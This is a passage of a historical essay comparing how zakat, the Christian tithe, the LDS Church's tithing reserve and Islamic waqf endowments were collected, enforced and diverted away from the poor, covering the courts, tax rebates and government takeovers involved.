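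*On the Notion of Economic Justice in Contemporary Islamic Thought* (Kuran, 1989) explains why this could make inequality worse. Zakat's traditional base covers farming, mining and precious metals, but in the modern world most poor households work in agriculture and most rich ones do not. Full payment and honest officials would not have fixed this, because the state would have collected more rice from people who were already poor.

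Scott notes that most villagers went on giving private zakat to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest workers. This is his answer to the fair suspicion that some of these grievances were excuses for keeping rice, since people who cared only about that would have stopped their private giving too.

The gifts to harvest workers also served the giver, and part of what looked like charity was closer to a wage. The gifts kept workers loyal at the time of year when labour was scarce, and landowners gave less to those whose manners or politics they disliked. After combine harvesters arrived in 1976 and replaced much of the hand labour, the gifts declined steadily. Thefts of rice from the larger farms increased, and poor villagers joked that this was "private zakat that one takes for oneself".

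Kuran concludes that private and official zakat go to people with different connections. In Kedah, the surest way to receive zakat regularly under the old system was to work loyally for a wealthy landlord. Under the new system, it was to enrol in a religious school or work for the zakat office. Neither system did much for destitute people without such connections.

Letting each village keep its own zakat would have resolved the farmers' main complaint but left poor villages with little to share. *Zakat In Malaysian rural development* (2013) reports that central collection within Kedah benefited the state's poor districts. A national pool could have helped poor states in the same way, but most states rejected it. Kedah, which is poor and might have gained from it, was among the most resistant.

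### Collection companies, payroll and the tax rebate

Malaysian states began to reorganise collection in the 1990s. The religious council for the federal territories, which include Kuala Lumpur, opened a professional Zakat Collection Centre in 1991, and several states set up similar bodies. The new bodies employed salaried staff, made payment easier and published accounts of what they collected and spent. Religious authorities also ruled that salaries were liable for zakat, which extended it to salaried officials, whose exemption had annoyed farmers in Sedaka.

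Employers can now deduct zakat from wages every month, as they do income tax. The tax rebate matters even more, which lets individuals who pay zakat to an official body subtract the whole payment from their income tax. Suppose a woman owes 5,000 ringgit in tax and pays 2,000 in zakat. Her tax bill falls to 3,000, so she still pays 5,000 in all. If she owed only 1,000 in tax, her tax bill would fall to zero, but she would pay 2,000 in all. Companies benefit less because they can only deduct zakat from their taxable income, up to a limit.

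Receipts grew enormously under these arrangements. In Selangor, the wealthy state around Kuala Lumpur, the zakat board's annual collections passed 1 billion ringgit in the early 2020s. But this growth doesn't show how much more Malaysians are giving, because the treasury bears the entire cost for anyone whose tax bill is larger than their zakat.

The rebate can even reduce the total people pay in tax and charity. Suppose the same woman used to pay her 5,000 ringgit in tax and give 2,000 to poor relatives, for a total of 7,000. If she pays the 2,000 to the official zakat body instead, the rebate lowers her total to 5,000. Official statistics record 2,000 ringgit of new zakat, but the treasury loses 2,000 and her relatives get nothing unless the zakat body chooses them. Only payments beyond the payer's tax bill, or beyond what they used to give privately, are new money from the payer. Similarly,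 a company whose windfall pledge earns a tax credit may give up much less than it announces.

The poor may still gain if the zakat bodies spend more of the money on them than the government would have. The rebate moves money out of ordinary taxation, but we cannot tell from zakat totals alone whether it also raises giving.

Kedah's rice farmers provide a rough check, because a rebate is worthless to anyone who earns too little to owe income tax. Free Malaysia Today's *Kedah padi farmers paid only 10% of tithe due, says MB* (2022) reported that the state's tithe board expected 51.5 million ringgit in rice zakat the previous year but received 5.3 million. The expected amount is an estimate based on the area planted with rice, but a payment rate of about 10% is no higher than the rate Scott found in Sedaka forty years earlier.

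Salaried workers also differ from farmers in that employers can deduct their zakat before paying them, and Kedah's board may have earned less trust than the boards in richer states. But if greater trust in official zakat had been the main reason collections grew in Malaysia, rice payments should have risen somewhat too. The rebate, payroll deduction and the wider base look like better explanations.

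### Indonesia's voluntary system

Indonesia regulates zakat collectors and leaves payment largely to individual Muslims. *Zakāt in Transition* describes how laws passed in 1999 and 2011 encouraged regional governments to run zakat bodies, which operate alongside private ones. According to *The Law of Zakat Management and Non-Governmental Zakat Collectors in Indonesia*, people still usually give the small zakat due at the end of Ramadan directly to the recipients rather than through either kind of body.

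Indonesia's tax benefit is smaller than Malaysia's. An Indonesian who pays zakat to an approved body deducts the payment from taxable income, so at a tax rate of 15%, a payment of 1 million rupiah saves 150,000 in tax and costs the giver 850,000. An increase in recorded zakat is therefore better evidence of more giving in Indonesia than in Malaysia, although people may still be paying approved bodies what they used to give directly.

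Politicians have become involved in running zakat even where payment is voluntary. *Zakat Institution Under the Government* (Huda, 2012) argues that the mayor of Padang, a city in West Sumatra, involved himself in the municipal zakat body to gain a source of money that would support his own position.

### Trust in the collector or fear of a penalty

Many people conclude from cases like these that zakat payers respond to trust and that threats achieve little. A good deal of evidence supports this. Sedaka's farmers cheated the state while giving to their neighbours. Pakistan's government set up a voluntary zakat fund in the 1950s, and Kuran reports that almost nobody contributed. In a 1987 Malaysian survey, about 60% of respondents wanted to choose for themselves who received their zakat.

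However, these cases are weak evidence about the effect of penalties because the authorities hardly used them. Two prosecutions in twenty years would not frighten many people, whatever they thought of the collector. Sedaka's party divisions offer a better comparison. Opposition supporters had more reason to resent a collector from the ruling party, so one would expect them to have paid much less than his allies. Scott found only a slight difference. He thinks it would have been larger if opposition supporters had not also been more afraid of prosecution. On his reading, even a weak threat made up for some of the distrust, though the village was small and he could not measure the two effects separately.

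Pakistan's receipts are even harder to reconcile with the claim. In 1986–87 the government raised 2 million rupees from voluntary payments and about 830 times as much by deduction, though its reputation was the same for both. Most of the savers whose zakat was deducted did not need to trust the government or fear a court, because the bank took the money before they had decided whether to pay.

The trust explanation would be much weaker if Kedah prosecuted many farmers and rice payments rose with no change in where the money went. Two other results would also count heavily against it. Malaysia might withdraw the rebate and lose most of its salary zakat while the collection bodies stayed as competent and open as before, or a trusted collector without a rebate or payroll deduction might raise no more than a distrusted one. If payments instead held up after the rebate ended, that would be the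 best evidence so far that trust can sustain them.

For now, how easily people can avoid zakat explains more about how much they pay than trust or penalties do. Distrust gives them a reason to avoid it, and how much they pay then depends on how difficult that is. In the 1980s, a Pakistani Sunni who wanted to avoid the deduction had to move his money every year or swear falsely that he was a Shia. The Supreme Court later allowed Sunnis to sign an honest form instead, which let them decline a tax that was still officially compulsory.

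## The Christian tithe: payment enforced, the poor's share lost

European farmers could not opt out of the tithe by signing a form, the way Pakistan's savers could with zakat. Kings and courts made farmers pay for about a thousand years, and English courts kept enforcing the tithe for centuries after the poor had lost most of their share.

### A tenth from everyone

Christians gave tithes long before any king required them to. In 585 a church council at Mâcon, in Burgundy, threatened to excommunicate people who didn't pay. But givers could usually decide which church received their tithe, and some decided what it was for. The historian Jean-Pierre Devroey describes a letter of about 748 in which Pope Zachary assigned tithes to priests and condemned letting givers decide what they were for.

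The Carolingians, the family that ruled most of western Europe in the eighth and ninth centuries, used royal power to enforce the tithe. Around 765, King Pippin told his bishops to make everyone pay, willing or not. His son Charlemagne wrote the tithe into public law in 779 and again in 794, and extended it at once to the lands he conquered in Saxony and Italy. *Caesarius of Arles and the Development of the Ecclesiastical Tithe* (Shuler, 2016) calls the secular enforcement of 779 a decisive moment. Enforcement went badly in Saxony, where Charlemagne was also forcing people to convert. Alcuin, a scholar at his court, complained in 796 that tithes had destroyed the Saxons' faith.

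The one-sentence clause of 779 required everyone to give a tithe and put the bishop in charge of how it was distributed. An early ninth-century rule then tied each household to the church where it had its children baptised, so bishops could roughly predict what each church would collect, and givers could no longer choose who received their tithe.

The church had rules for dividing its income before it made the tithe compulsory. In the 490s, Pope Gelasius split church income into four equal parts, for the bishop, the clergy, the poor and the church buildings. Several Spanish councils divided income into thirds and gave the poor no separate part. Frankish rules from about 802 gave a third to the poor and to travellers. They also required priests to list who had paid and to divide the tithe in front of witnesses, so villagers could see what came in and where it went.

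People entitled to a share were more likely to receive it if they could defend it. In the late seventh century, according to an article on the history website Brewminate, the clergy of Ravenna accused their archbishop, Theodore, of stealing their quarter. They knew how much they were owed and were important enough to complain, while the poor depended on others to complain for them.

Tithes were also turning into property that people could trade. A church council in the 840s insisted that laymen with private chapels leave the tithes to the priests and not use them to feed their dogs and whores. A century later, bishops in Bavaria were themselves giving tithing rights to laymen in exchange for land.

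### How monasteries took over the English tithe

Under the laws of the English king Edgar, from about 960, officials could take the tithe from a farmer who refused to pay it, leave him a tenth of his crop, and split the other eight tenths between his lord and the bishop. A farmer with 100 sacks who withheld the 10 he owed could lose 90. A law of King Æthelred in 1014 reserved a third of the tithe for the poor, but it set no comparable penalty for a priest who kept that third.

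In a typical parish, the tithe went to a priest called the rector. A patron, usually the local landowner, had the right to choose him. From the twelfth century, many patrons gave this right to a monastery, often in return for prayers. With the bishop's permission, the monastery could then become the permanent rector itself, an arrangement lawyers called appropriation. It collected the tithe and appointed a vicar to do the priest's work. The monks usually kept the "great tithes" on grain and hay, while the vicar lived on the "small tithes" on things like lambs, wool and eggs.

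Suppose a parish's tithes were worth £30 a year, and the great tithes made up £20 of that. After appropriation the farmers still paid £30, but £20 of it went to a monastery that might be fifty miles away. By the 1530s, monasteries and other religious bodies had appropriated more than a third of England's roughly 9,000 parishes.

Parliament tried to save something for the poor. Under a 1391 statute, every new licence for an appropriation had to require the bishop to set a suitable yearly sum for the monastery to pay to the poor of the parish. The statute also required an adequate income for the vicar. In 1402, Parliament had to order people to obey it. The 1402 act, reproduced in vLex's *Enforcement of 15 Ric. 2 c. 6 Act 1402*, gave monasteries that had broken the rule since 1391 until the following Easter to comply, or the appropriation would be void.

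The penalty was severe, because a monastery that kept back a small payment could lose the whole tithe. But someone had to prove the breach, and the people most likely to notice it were poor villagers with no money for a lawsuit. The statute also left older appropriations alone and set no minimum. If the bishop chose ten shillings (half a pound) for the £30 parish, the poor got a sixtieth of the tithe. A quarter would have been £7.50, fifteen times as much. A fixed sum also lost value as prices rose, whereas a tithe paid in grain rose in value with the price of grain.

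Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries and took their property, including their tithes. The Crown then sold or gave many of these tithes to courtiers, officials and landowners. A lay owner replaced the monastery as rector and could collect the great tithes without being a priest or ever visiting the parish. Scott, citing the historian Eric Evans, reports that laymen held at least a third of all English tithes by 1600.

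Parliament did attach a charitable duty to some of this property. An act of 1536 required the new holders of the smaller monasteries to keep up a household there and offer hospitality, as the monks had done. The fine for neglecting this duty was £6 13s. 4d. a month, but it went to the king, so a traveller who was turned away gained nothing by reporting the owner. Parliament repealed the rule in 1624.

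### Courts that worked for the owner

The new owners got much better help in collecting tithes. An act of 1540 let laymen sue for them in the church courts. Under another act, in 1549, a farmer who carried off his crop without setting aside the tithe owed three times the tithe's value.

Triple damages gave farmers a reason to pay before the tithe owner sued. Ignoring legal costs, a farmer could expect to save money by withholding the tithe only if the chance that the owner would sue and win was below one in three, whatever the size of the farm. Quakers, who objected to tithes on religious grounds, still refused to pay from the 1650s onwards, and many went to prison or lost livestock worth far more than they owed.

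Tithes were still enforced after the poor lost their share, partly because tithe owners had more to gain from a lawsuit than the poor did. A tithe owner knew what he was owed from each field and kept whatever he won. The poor of a parish rarely had a definite sum to claim, and no one of them would have recovered enough to justify the cost of suing. After the Crown sold the tithes, a lay owner could also argue that he had paid full price for them and that restoring the poor's share would take his property.

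Medieval rules gave part of the tithe to church buildings and part to the poor, but only the duty to the buildings survived. Lay rectors inherited the duty to repair the chancel, the part of the church around the altar, and parishes could take them to court over it. In 2003 the House of Lords held a Warwickshire couple, the Wallbanks, liable for the chancel at Aston Cantlow because they owned land that carried a rector's obligations. They eventually faced a repair bill of about £187,000. Unlike the poor's share, the repair duty had both a definite cost and a local body able to sue for it.

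How much the poor lost is uncertain. The quarters and thirds show what popes, kings and councils wanted, but no one has records of what thousands of village rectors gave away. Some rectors probably gave very little even before monasteries took over parish tithes, and monasteries gave alms too. From 1601, the Elizabethan Poor Law also made every parish in England tax its inhabitants to support the poor. The law counted lay-owned tithes as taxable property, so some tithe money went back to the poor. But this happened through a new tax with its own collectors and penalties, which farmers paid on top of the tithe.

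### Small sheaves and large riots

In France the Catholic Church kept most of its tithes until the Revolution, but there too much of the money went to monasteries and cathedral chapters instead of the parish. Scott cites surveys from about that time in which the tithe made up two-thirds of the church's income. One chapter near Toulouse had an income of 77,887 livres and gave 839, about 1%, in alms. This is a single institution, and others may have been more generous, but it suggests how little a religious owner of tithes could get away with giving.

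Farmers responded much like the Malay rice growers Scott lived among. They cut some of the crop before the collector arrived, or made every tenth sheaf thinner than the other nine. They planted crops that local custom exempted, and fought long disputes over whether potatoes or buckwheat were exempt. Collectors watched most closely where they had most to gain. In some regions the parish clergy could keep the tithe on newly cleared land for ten or twenty years before it passed to the tithe's main owner, and Scott notes that they were especially good at finding new fields.

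Sometimes people resisted openly. Scott gives examples from Savoy, which was then a separate state. In 1615 a commune refused to pay its wine tithe and threatened to throw the collector into the Rhône. In 1682 a parish priest led his villagers in stoning the monks who had come for the grain. In 1736 peasants in disguise sacked a collector's granary, and the authorities could find no one willing to testify. As the 1682 case shows, a quarrel over tithes could set payers and local clergy against a distant tithe owner.

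As with the Malay villagers, Scott thinks self-interest explains only part of this, because the peasants also had detailed ideas about what a fair tithe would be. Some French parishes asked in their 1789 grievance lists for the tithe to go back to the parish priest and the poor, which supports his view. The lists show that people remembered what the tithe was supposed to be for, centuries after much of it had gone elsewhere. They don't prove that the same people would have paid a reformed tithe in full, since petitioners have good reason to sound public-spirited.

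In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished the church's tithes without compensation, though laymen who owned tithes were to receive it. The Assembly promised to find other ways to pay for worship, the clergy, poor relief and church repairs, which were much the same purposes the tithe was meant to serve. The Abbé Sieyès, a clergyman and one of the Revolution's leading writers, objected that abolition would be a gift to landowners. He had a point, because the Assembly later let landlords add the value of the old tithe to their tenants' rent. The tithe had stopped helping the poor before 1789, and they did not automatically benefit from its abolition.

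The case for payment was weakest in Ireland, where about four-fifths of the population was Catholic and the tithe supported the Protestant Church of Ireland. A campaign of refusal began in County Kilkenny in 1830 and became known as the Tithe War. Neighbours hid cattle from officials or refused to bid for seized animals at auction. Crowds and police killed one another in several clashes, and in 1834 soldiers shot at least a dozen people at Rathcormac, County Cork, while collecting a widow's debt of 40 shillings. The government took over collecting the arrears for 1831 and recovered about £12,000 of the £104,000 owed.

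Mass refusal limits what enforcement can do. The English courts could deal with Quakers and the occasional stubborn farmer, but no court could sue most of a country. In 1838 Parliament cut the Irish tithe charge by a quarter and moved it from tenants to landlords. Landlords could recover it through the rent, which made the payment harder for tenants to see and much harder to refuse.

England had already made a similar change with the Tithe Commutation Act of 1836, which replaced the remaining tithes in kind with a money charge on land. The charge rose and fell with the seven-year average price of wheat, barley and oats. This fixed a flaw in the old tithe, which took a tenth of the whole crop regardless of what it had cost to grow. A farmer who spent £95 on drainage and manure to grow £100 more of grain owed another £10 in tithe, and ended up £5 worse off.

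Commutation did not restore the poor's share. The same tithe owners, lay and clerical, received the new charge. When Parliament abolished it in 1936, these owners received government stock as compensation, and landowners went on paying annuities to the state until 1977, more than four hundred years after the Dissolution.

### A tenth of income and a hidden reserve

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints still asks its members for a tenth of their income, though no court collects it. Once a year, members tell the leader of their congregation whether they have paid a full tithe. Those who haven't generally cannot enter the church's temples, where it performs its most sacred ceremonies. These include marriages that the church teaches will last for eternity, so a mother who stops paying may miss her daughter's wedding. Leaders don't ask for tax returns, and members work out for themselves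 what counts as income. The system relies on honesty as much as the private zakat on silver did, but members who admit to not paying can lose access to the temples straight away.

Members know much less about what the church does with their tithes. The church has not published detailed accounts of its spending since 1959. It puts part of its yearly income into a reserve. Ensign Peak Advisors, a company the church controls, has managed this fund since 1997, when the fund held about $7 billion.

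American law requires large investment managers to publish their holdings of listed shares every quarter. *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023), from the church's settlement with the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, describes how the church and Ensign Peak avoided this. The SEC found that Ensign Peak, with the approval of the church's senior leaders, filed the forms in the names of shell companies, eventually thirteen of them, that had no say over the investments. Ensign Peak gave the companies addresses around the country and phone numbers that went straight to voicemail, and chose signatories with common names and little presence on social media.

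The church's own auditors warned twice that the regulator might object. In 2018 a website linked the companies to the church. Two of the people signing the forms then resigned, but Ensign Peak replaced them and continued the practice. It first filed under its own name in February 2020, reporting shares worth about $37.8 billion.

Ensign Peak paid a $4 million penalty and the church paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties totaled about 13 cents for every $1,000 of shares. The violation concerned missing and misleading forms. Ensign Peak could have filed every form correctly and still kept the same reserve without spending any of it.

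The church defends the reserve as ordinary prudence. Friedland (2025), in *Huntsman v. Corporation of the President*, quotes Gordon Hinckley, later the church's president, saying in 1991 that the church would spend no more than it received and set aside a fixed percentage for a "rainy day". He repeated the point in 1995. Sam Penrod, a church spokesman, has said that senior leaders manage donations carefully and wisely. The church also reports spending over $1 billion a year on welfare and humanitarian aid, and it never promised that tithing was mainly for the poor.

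A worldwide church has good reason to save, since its income falls in a recession, when its members need more help. But nobody can tell whether a reserve is sensible or excessive without knowing its size and the yearly spending it is meant to cover, and members knew neither. According to the SEC, the church worried that disclosure would have negative consequences because the portfolio was so large. Hinckley had told members in speeches that a reserve existed, which counts in the church's favour, but he gave no indication of its size.

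### Donors in court

The best-known lawsuit came from James Huntsman, a former member who had given the church more than $1 million in cash, plus shares, between 2003 and 2015. In 2019 David Nielsen, a former portfolio manager at Ensign Peak, complained to the US tax authorities that the church was misusing tithing on commercial ventures, including City Creek Center, a shopping mall opposite the temple in Salt Lake City. Huntsman asked for his donations back and sued for fraud when the church refused.

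Church leaders had repeatedly said that no tithing would go into the mall. Ensign Peak supplied about $1.4 billion for it. The church said this money came from investment earnings. Suppose a member gives $100 and the church invests it until it is worth $150. By the church's account, only the original $100 is tithing, so it can spend the other $50 on a mall and still keep its word.

In January 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states accepted this, holding that no reasonable juror could find that the church had misrepresented the source of the money. Friedland's opinion relies on Hinckley's first announcement of the project, in 2003, which mentioned "earnings of invested reserve funds", though some later statements left that out. Before the case reached this larger panel, three judges of the same court had split over whether the claim about the mall should go ahead.

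Laura Gaddy and two other former members lost a different case in August 2025. They accused the church of lying about its history and its use of tithing. *Gaddy v. The Corporation of the President* (Eid, 2025) held that courts could not judge the claim about history because it turned on the truth of religious beliefs. The tithing claim failed because the plaintiffs had not adequately connected their loss to what the church said it would do with the money. The more strongly donors feel that God commands them to pay, the harder it is for them to prove this kind of fraud, since they must show that a statement about spending led them to pay.

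In the latest ruling, on August 31, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously agreed with a lower court that nine donors had sued too late. They had brought four lawsuits, the first in October 2023. According to Deseret News (2026), which the church owns, the donors had three years to sue from when they should have known the facts behind their claims. Those facts concerned a portfolio that Ensign Peak had kept out of its own filings for more than twenty years. Semerad (2026), in *Court dismisses another LDS tithing case*, reports that the decision rules out future lawsuits based on Nielsen's accusations.

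The courts have not yet decided whether judges may examine how a church spends donations. In all three cases they rejected the tithing claims on other grounds. Gene Schaerr, a lawyer who represented other religious groups supporting the church, told Deseret News that the US Constitution's protection of religious freedom forbids such lawsuits. A judge who had to choose between a new temple and a food programme would be making a religious decision. But a judge can check whether a church did what it told donors it would do without deciding any religious question, as Friedland did in the court's opinion.

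Even if the plaintiffs had won, the ruling would have done little to make the church use donations for a particular purpose. They wanted their money back, saying the church had misled them. Fraud claims depend on what the church told donors, so a church that promised nothing specific, or chose its words carefully, could put nearly everything into shares and still win. A court can enforce a purpose only if it is definite and someone has standing to demand it, so it also matters who could sue an AI company over a pledge. The people a larger aid budget would have helped were not parties to any of these cases.

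Donors may do better in court when a collection has a stated use. David O'Connell is suing the US Conference of Catholic Bishops over Peter's Pence, a yearly collection for the pope, and says the bishops misrepresented where the money would go. The bishops argued that the case should be dismissed at the start on religious freedom grounds, but the trial court disagreed. Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Interlocutory Appeal of Church Autonomy Ruling* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused in May 2026 to hear their appeal. The case continues in the lower court.

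## The waqf: an endowment its founder could not take back

Members who sued the Latter-day Saints over tithing had to rely on what church leaders had said in speeches. The founder of a waqf, by contrast, wrote down what the money was for, registered the document with a court and gave up his right to change it. Waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals, fountains and soup kitchens across the Muslim world for more than a thousand years. They also enriched many founders' families, and governments eventually took most of them over.

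### How a waqf worked

A waqf began when a living owner declared that some property would serve a stated purpose forever. By Ottoman times, according to Abdur-Rashid's *Financing Kindness as a Society* (2021), jurists required a written declaration approved by a court, an identified property, a named beneficiary and a founder who acted freely. Once the waqf was made, nobody could sell the property, give it away or inherit it. The eighth-century jurist Abu Hanifa thought a founder could still revoke a waqf, but even his own school later rejected this view.

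The property was normally land or buildings, since money is easy to move and spend. The mutawalli collected the rent, hired staff and paid for the service. Founders named the first mutawalli in the deed and usually set a rule for choosing his successors. A local judge supervised him and settled disputes. Kuran (2001) points out in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* that a traditional waqf was not a legal person in the way a company is, so the mutawalli had to sue and be sued in his own name.

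Jurists traced all this to land that Umar, who later became caliph, owned at the oasis of Khaybar. According to tradition, Muhammad advised him to give away what the land produced without selling the land itself. Umar assigned the produce to the poor, travellers, his own relatives and several other groups. He made his daughter Hafsa trustee for life and let the trustee eat from the harvest within reason. So the model waqf already let the founder's family benefit, both as named beneficiaries and through the trustee's share.

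The story may have originated long after the events it describes. The Quran does not mention waqfs, and Kuran dates their legal form to the century or so after 755. He suspects that jurists circulated many of the reports about Muhammad's time to give existing foundations a religious basis.

By the end of the eighteenth century, the Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs, with a combined income equal to roughly a third of the state's revenue. Waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day, about 4% of the city. But the size of the system is a poor guide to how much it redistributed. Kuran also lists waqfs that organised picnics for a guild, subsidised rare roses or looked after storks.

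### A soup kitchen in Jerusalem

Hürrem, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Suleyman the Magnificent, founded the Haseki Sultan waqf in Jerusalem in 1552. She endowed it with 26 villages, several shops, a covered bazaar, two soap works, eleven flour mills and two bathhouses in Palestine and Lebanon. For centuries the income paid for a huge soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and travellers.

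The Ottomans had conquered the region only a few decades earlier and wanted its people's loyalty. Kuran thinks Hürrem probably received the property on the understanding that part of it would fund social services. If so, the waqf was more like a government programme than a rich woman's sacrifice.

Her deed named "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy" as beneficiaries, but also righteous believers who lived near the holy places. Almost any Muslim in greater Jerusalem could claim to be weak or devout. Within a few generations a great many families, including some of the richest, were drawing an income from the waqf. An Ottoman governor got himself onto the payroll and used the waqf to reward his supporters.

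Officials in Istanbul repeatedly tried to trim the list, but they also wanted to keep Jerusalem's leading families happy, and after each purge the managers went back to adding upper-class names.

Yet the waqf could also follow its deed very strictly. In 1789, 237 years after its founding, some employees asked the mutawalli to hire a money changer because the waqf was handling more cash than before. He refused because the deed had not provided for the post, although the waqf supported rich people whom Hürrem would hardly have called needy.

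The wording explains part of the difference, because the rules on staff were much tighter than the description of who deserved help. Influence also mattered, since a governor who wanted a stipend could put pressure on the mutawalli, while nobody powerful cared about the money changer. A definite test of need, like the nisab for zakat, would have given a judge something to check, though a sum of money fixed in 1552 would have meant little by 1789.

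### Why rulers usually left waqfs alone

Rulers usually taxed waqf property at reduced rates or not at all, so each new waqf permanently shrank their tax base. Kuran argues that rulers tolerated this because of an unspoken bargain.

In seventh-century Arabia, most wealth was in herds and merchandise. After the conquests, the richest Muslims owned farmland and buildings in Syria and Iraq, which they could not hide or move. A ruler short of money could confiscate this property, even if he had promised not to. Giving it to a waqf made it sacred, so a ruler who seized it would look impious, and the judges, clerics and families who depended on it would oppose him.

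In return, founders were supposed to provide something useful to the public, so the ruler didn't have to. The officials who might have defended the treasury were often landowners and wanted the same protection. The waqf therefore had powerful defenders, which zakat's limits on taxation had lacked.

The waqf thus supported two promises. The public could believe the founder's promise because the court would not let him take the shops back, and the founder could believe the ruler's because the ruler would lose support if he broke it. Kuran is mainly concerned with the ruler's promise, but without it the founder's promise would have been worth much less to a school that depended on the rent.

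Rulers sometimes tried to take waqf property. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, at least six of its Mamluk sultans tried to seize major waqfs. They mostly failed, chiefly because judges resisted. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property to pay for his army and public works. The resulting anger affected the struggle to succeed him, and his son Bayezid II gave the villages back.

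Evidence about who founded waqfs also supports Kuran. In eighteenth-century Turkey, 80% to 90% of founders belonged to the ruling class, which had the most property and the most to fear from the sultan. Officials in seventeenth-century Istanbul faced a high risk of confiscation and execution, which seems to have encouraged them to found waqfs for their families. Such waqfs were much rarer in Bursa, where officials felt safer at the time. Piety alone would not easily explain that difference, but the comparison covers only a few places, and Bursa differed from Istanbul in other ways.

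People expected the rich to share, and founders generally did so in exchange for the protection a waqf gave their property. A rich man who founded no waqf gave the sultan a widely accepted excuse to take his property. Of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 75% served both the founder's family and outsiders, 18% were purely charitable, and only 7% served the family alone. These percentages count waqfs, so they don't show how much of the income went to outsiders.

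### What founders kept

Jurists accepted waqfs that mainly supported the founder's relatives, because they regarded providing for one's family as charity. Jewish law, by contrast, treated consecrating property for one's own benefit as sacrilege. A Muslim founder could make himself the first mutawalli, draw a salary and hire his relatives. Maliki jurists barred founders from being among the first beneficiaries, but a founder could get around this rule by naming his small child and managing the money on the child's behalf.

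According to Kuran, the mutawalli of a family waqf normally took 10 to 15% of its income. Suppose a merchant endows shops that earn 1,000 silver coins a year in rent. His deed gives 300 to a schoolteacher, 15% to the mutawalli and the rest to his family. If he is the mutawalli, he and his family receive 700. If the rent rises to 1,500 and the teacher's pay stays the same, they receive 1,200, and the school's share falls from 30% to 20%. Under some deeds the mutawalli's pay was whatever remained after other expenses, so he kept any money he saved by spending less on the school.

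Founders also used waqfs to get around inheritance law. The Quran lets people leave only a third of their estate as they choose and divides the rest among relatives in fixed shares, with a daughter receiving half as much as a son. Endowed property was no longer part of the estate, so a founder could favour one son, exclude another or stop his heirs from breaking up a large farm.

This could hurt women or help them. Between 1800 and 1860, 98% of new family waqfs in Tripoli, in modern Lebanon, included daughters among the beneficiaries, compared with 12% in Nablus, in Palestine. Women founded 47% of the new waqfs in Tripoli and 12% in Nablus. Some founders also provided for freed slaves, who had no right to inherit from them.

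It is harder to defend the officials who took over state land, registered it as their own and then put it into a family waqf. Their colleagues tended to ignore this because they might want to do the same.

The problem was difficult to fix because most founders of family waqfs broke no rule. A sultan who was free to seize a waqf for doing too little good could have seized any waqf he wanted by making that accusation. Kuran suggests that nineteenth-century reformers could have taxed family waqfs like other private income and exempted them only in proportion to the services they delivered. The merchant would then have paid tax on the 700 coins that went to his family but not on the 300 for the school.

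### Stale purposes and bad bargains

Kuran calls the waqf's central principle "static perpetuity", meaning the purpose and the way of pursuing it were both supposed to stay fixed. He imagines a waqf that maintains an inn for caravans. Two centuries later the trade route moves and the inn stands empty. Unless the founder had allowed for this, the mutawalli could not use the rent to run a port, or even another inn.

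Jurists saw the danger and made relief of the poor the fallback purpose of every waqf. The typical Ottoman deed also listed changes the mutawalli could make, but he could revise the original terms only once unless the deed explicitly allowed more, so a mutawalli who had used that revision to adapt to one new trade route could not lawfully adapt to the next.

Some founders endowed money instead of buildings, and the mutawalli lent it out at interest. These cash waqfs were controversial because Islamic law restricted interest and classical jurists wanted endowments to be immovable property. Even so, cash waqfs made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs by the sixteenth century. Lending was more flexible than owning a farm, but founders usually fixed the interest rate. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a hundred years.

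Fixed rates also let the mutawallis, who managed the waqfs, profit at the beneficiaries' expense. In eighteenth-century Bursa, mutawallis borrowed from their own waqfs and lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul, where rates were higher. A mutawalli who borrowed 1,000 coins at 10% and lent them at 15% made 50 coins a year. He had paid the waqf the rate its founder set, but he kept the 50 coins that could have gone to the poor or the school.

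Long leases did similar damage. Jurists limited leases of waqf property to one year, or three for land, to stop mutawallis from giving it away cheaply. But a tenant with a one-year lease has little reason to make repairs, so mutawallis signed long leases that lapsed for a few days every so often and then resumed. Tenants looked after the buildings better, and in time their children inherited the leases at the old rent. Some of their descendants claimed to own the property and used bribes or force to back the claim. Historians disagree about how much property waqfs lost this way.

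A mutawalli could also exchange one property for another if a judge agreed that the waqf would benefit. Such exchanges were useful when a building no longer earned anything, but a mutawalli could also trade the waqf's good farm for a relative's poor one if the judge was careless or willing to take a bribe. Shortly before the Ottoman conquest of Egypt, a judge ruled that the land under the al-Azhar mosque and college in Cairo could go to someone who wanted to build a mansion. In fourteenth-century Shiraz, Iran, corrupt mutawallis controlled practically all the property of the city's 500 waqfs, according to contemporary accounts.

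Judges were meant to prevent this, but much depended on who complained. Relatives whom a founder had disinherited had good reason to sue, and some won. One Palestinian widow successfully sued her only son for withholding the inheritance due to her and her daughters, which he claimed his father had put into a waqf. Such lawsuits could break up a waqf, but they did not make it serve the poor better. The people who ate at a soup kitchen, like the poor of an English parish, each had too little at stake to sue.

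### Governments take over

In 1630 Koçi Bey, an adviser at the Ottoman palace, urged the sultan to take over most of the empire's waqfs and abolish the family ones. He argued that they existed to build up private fortunes and did little for charity. Later sultans gradually followed his advice.

In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II set up a ministry of endowments. According to Kuran, an 1839 decree attached every waqf in the empire to an imperial ministry. Officials could now use one waqf's income to support another, or for purposes no founder had chosen. They spent some of this income on imperial parades, new palaces, streetcars and repayments to foreign lenders. Abdur-Rashid reports that the money allotted to waqfs fell to less than half its earlier level.

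Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, nationalised all existing waqf land in 1812. He left the law on founding waqfs in place, and rich Egyptians created huge new ones over the following decades. They may have thought the seizure would not happen again, or they may have had no safer place for their wealth. In the 1860s the government ordered the income of all charitable waqfs to go into a common treasury and could then spend the money as it liked.

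After army officers seized power in Egypt in 1952, the new government abolished family waqfs within months and passed their property to the founders or beneficiaries. A 1953 law let the ministry of endowments redirect a charitable waqf's income to other causes, whatever its deed said. From 1957 the government also moved waqf farmland into its land reform, which sold plots to small farmers. This overrode the founders' wishes more completely than the Mamluks had, but some poor families probably gained more from a plot of land than they would have under the old deeds.

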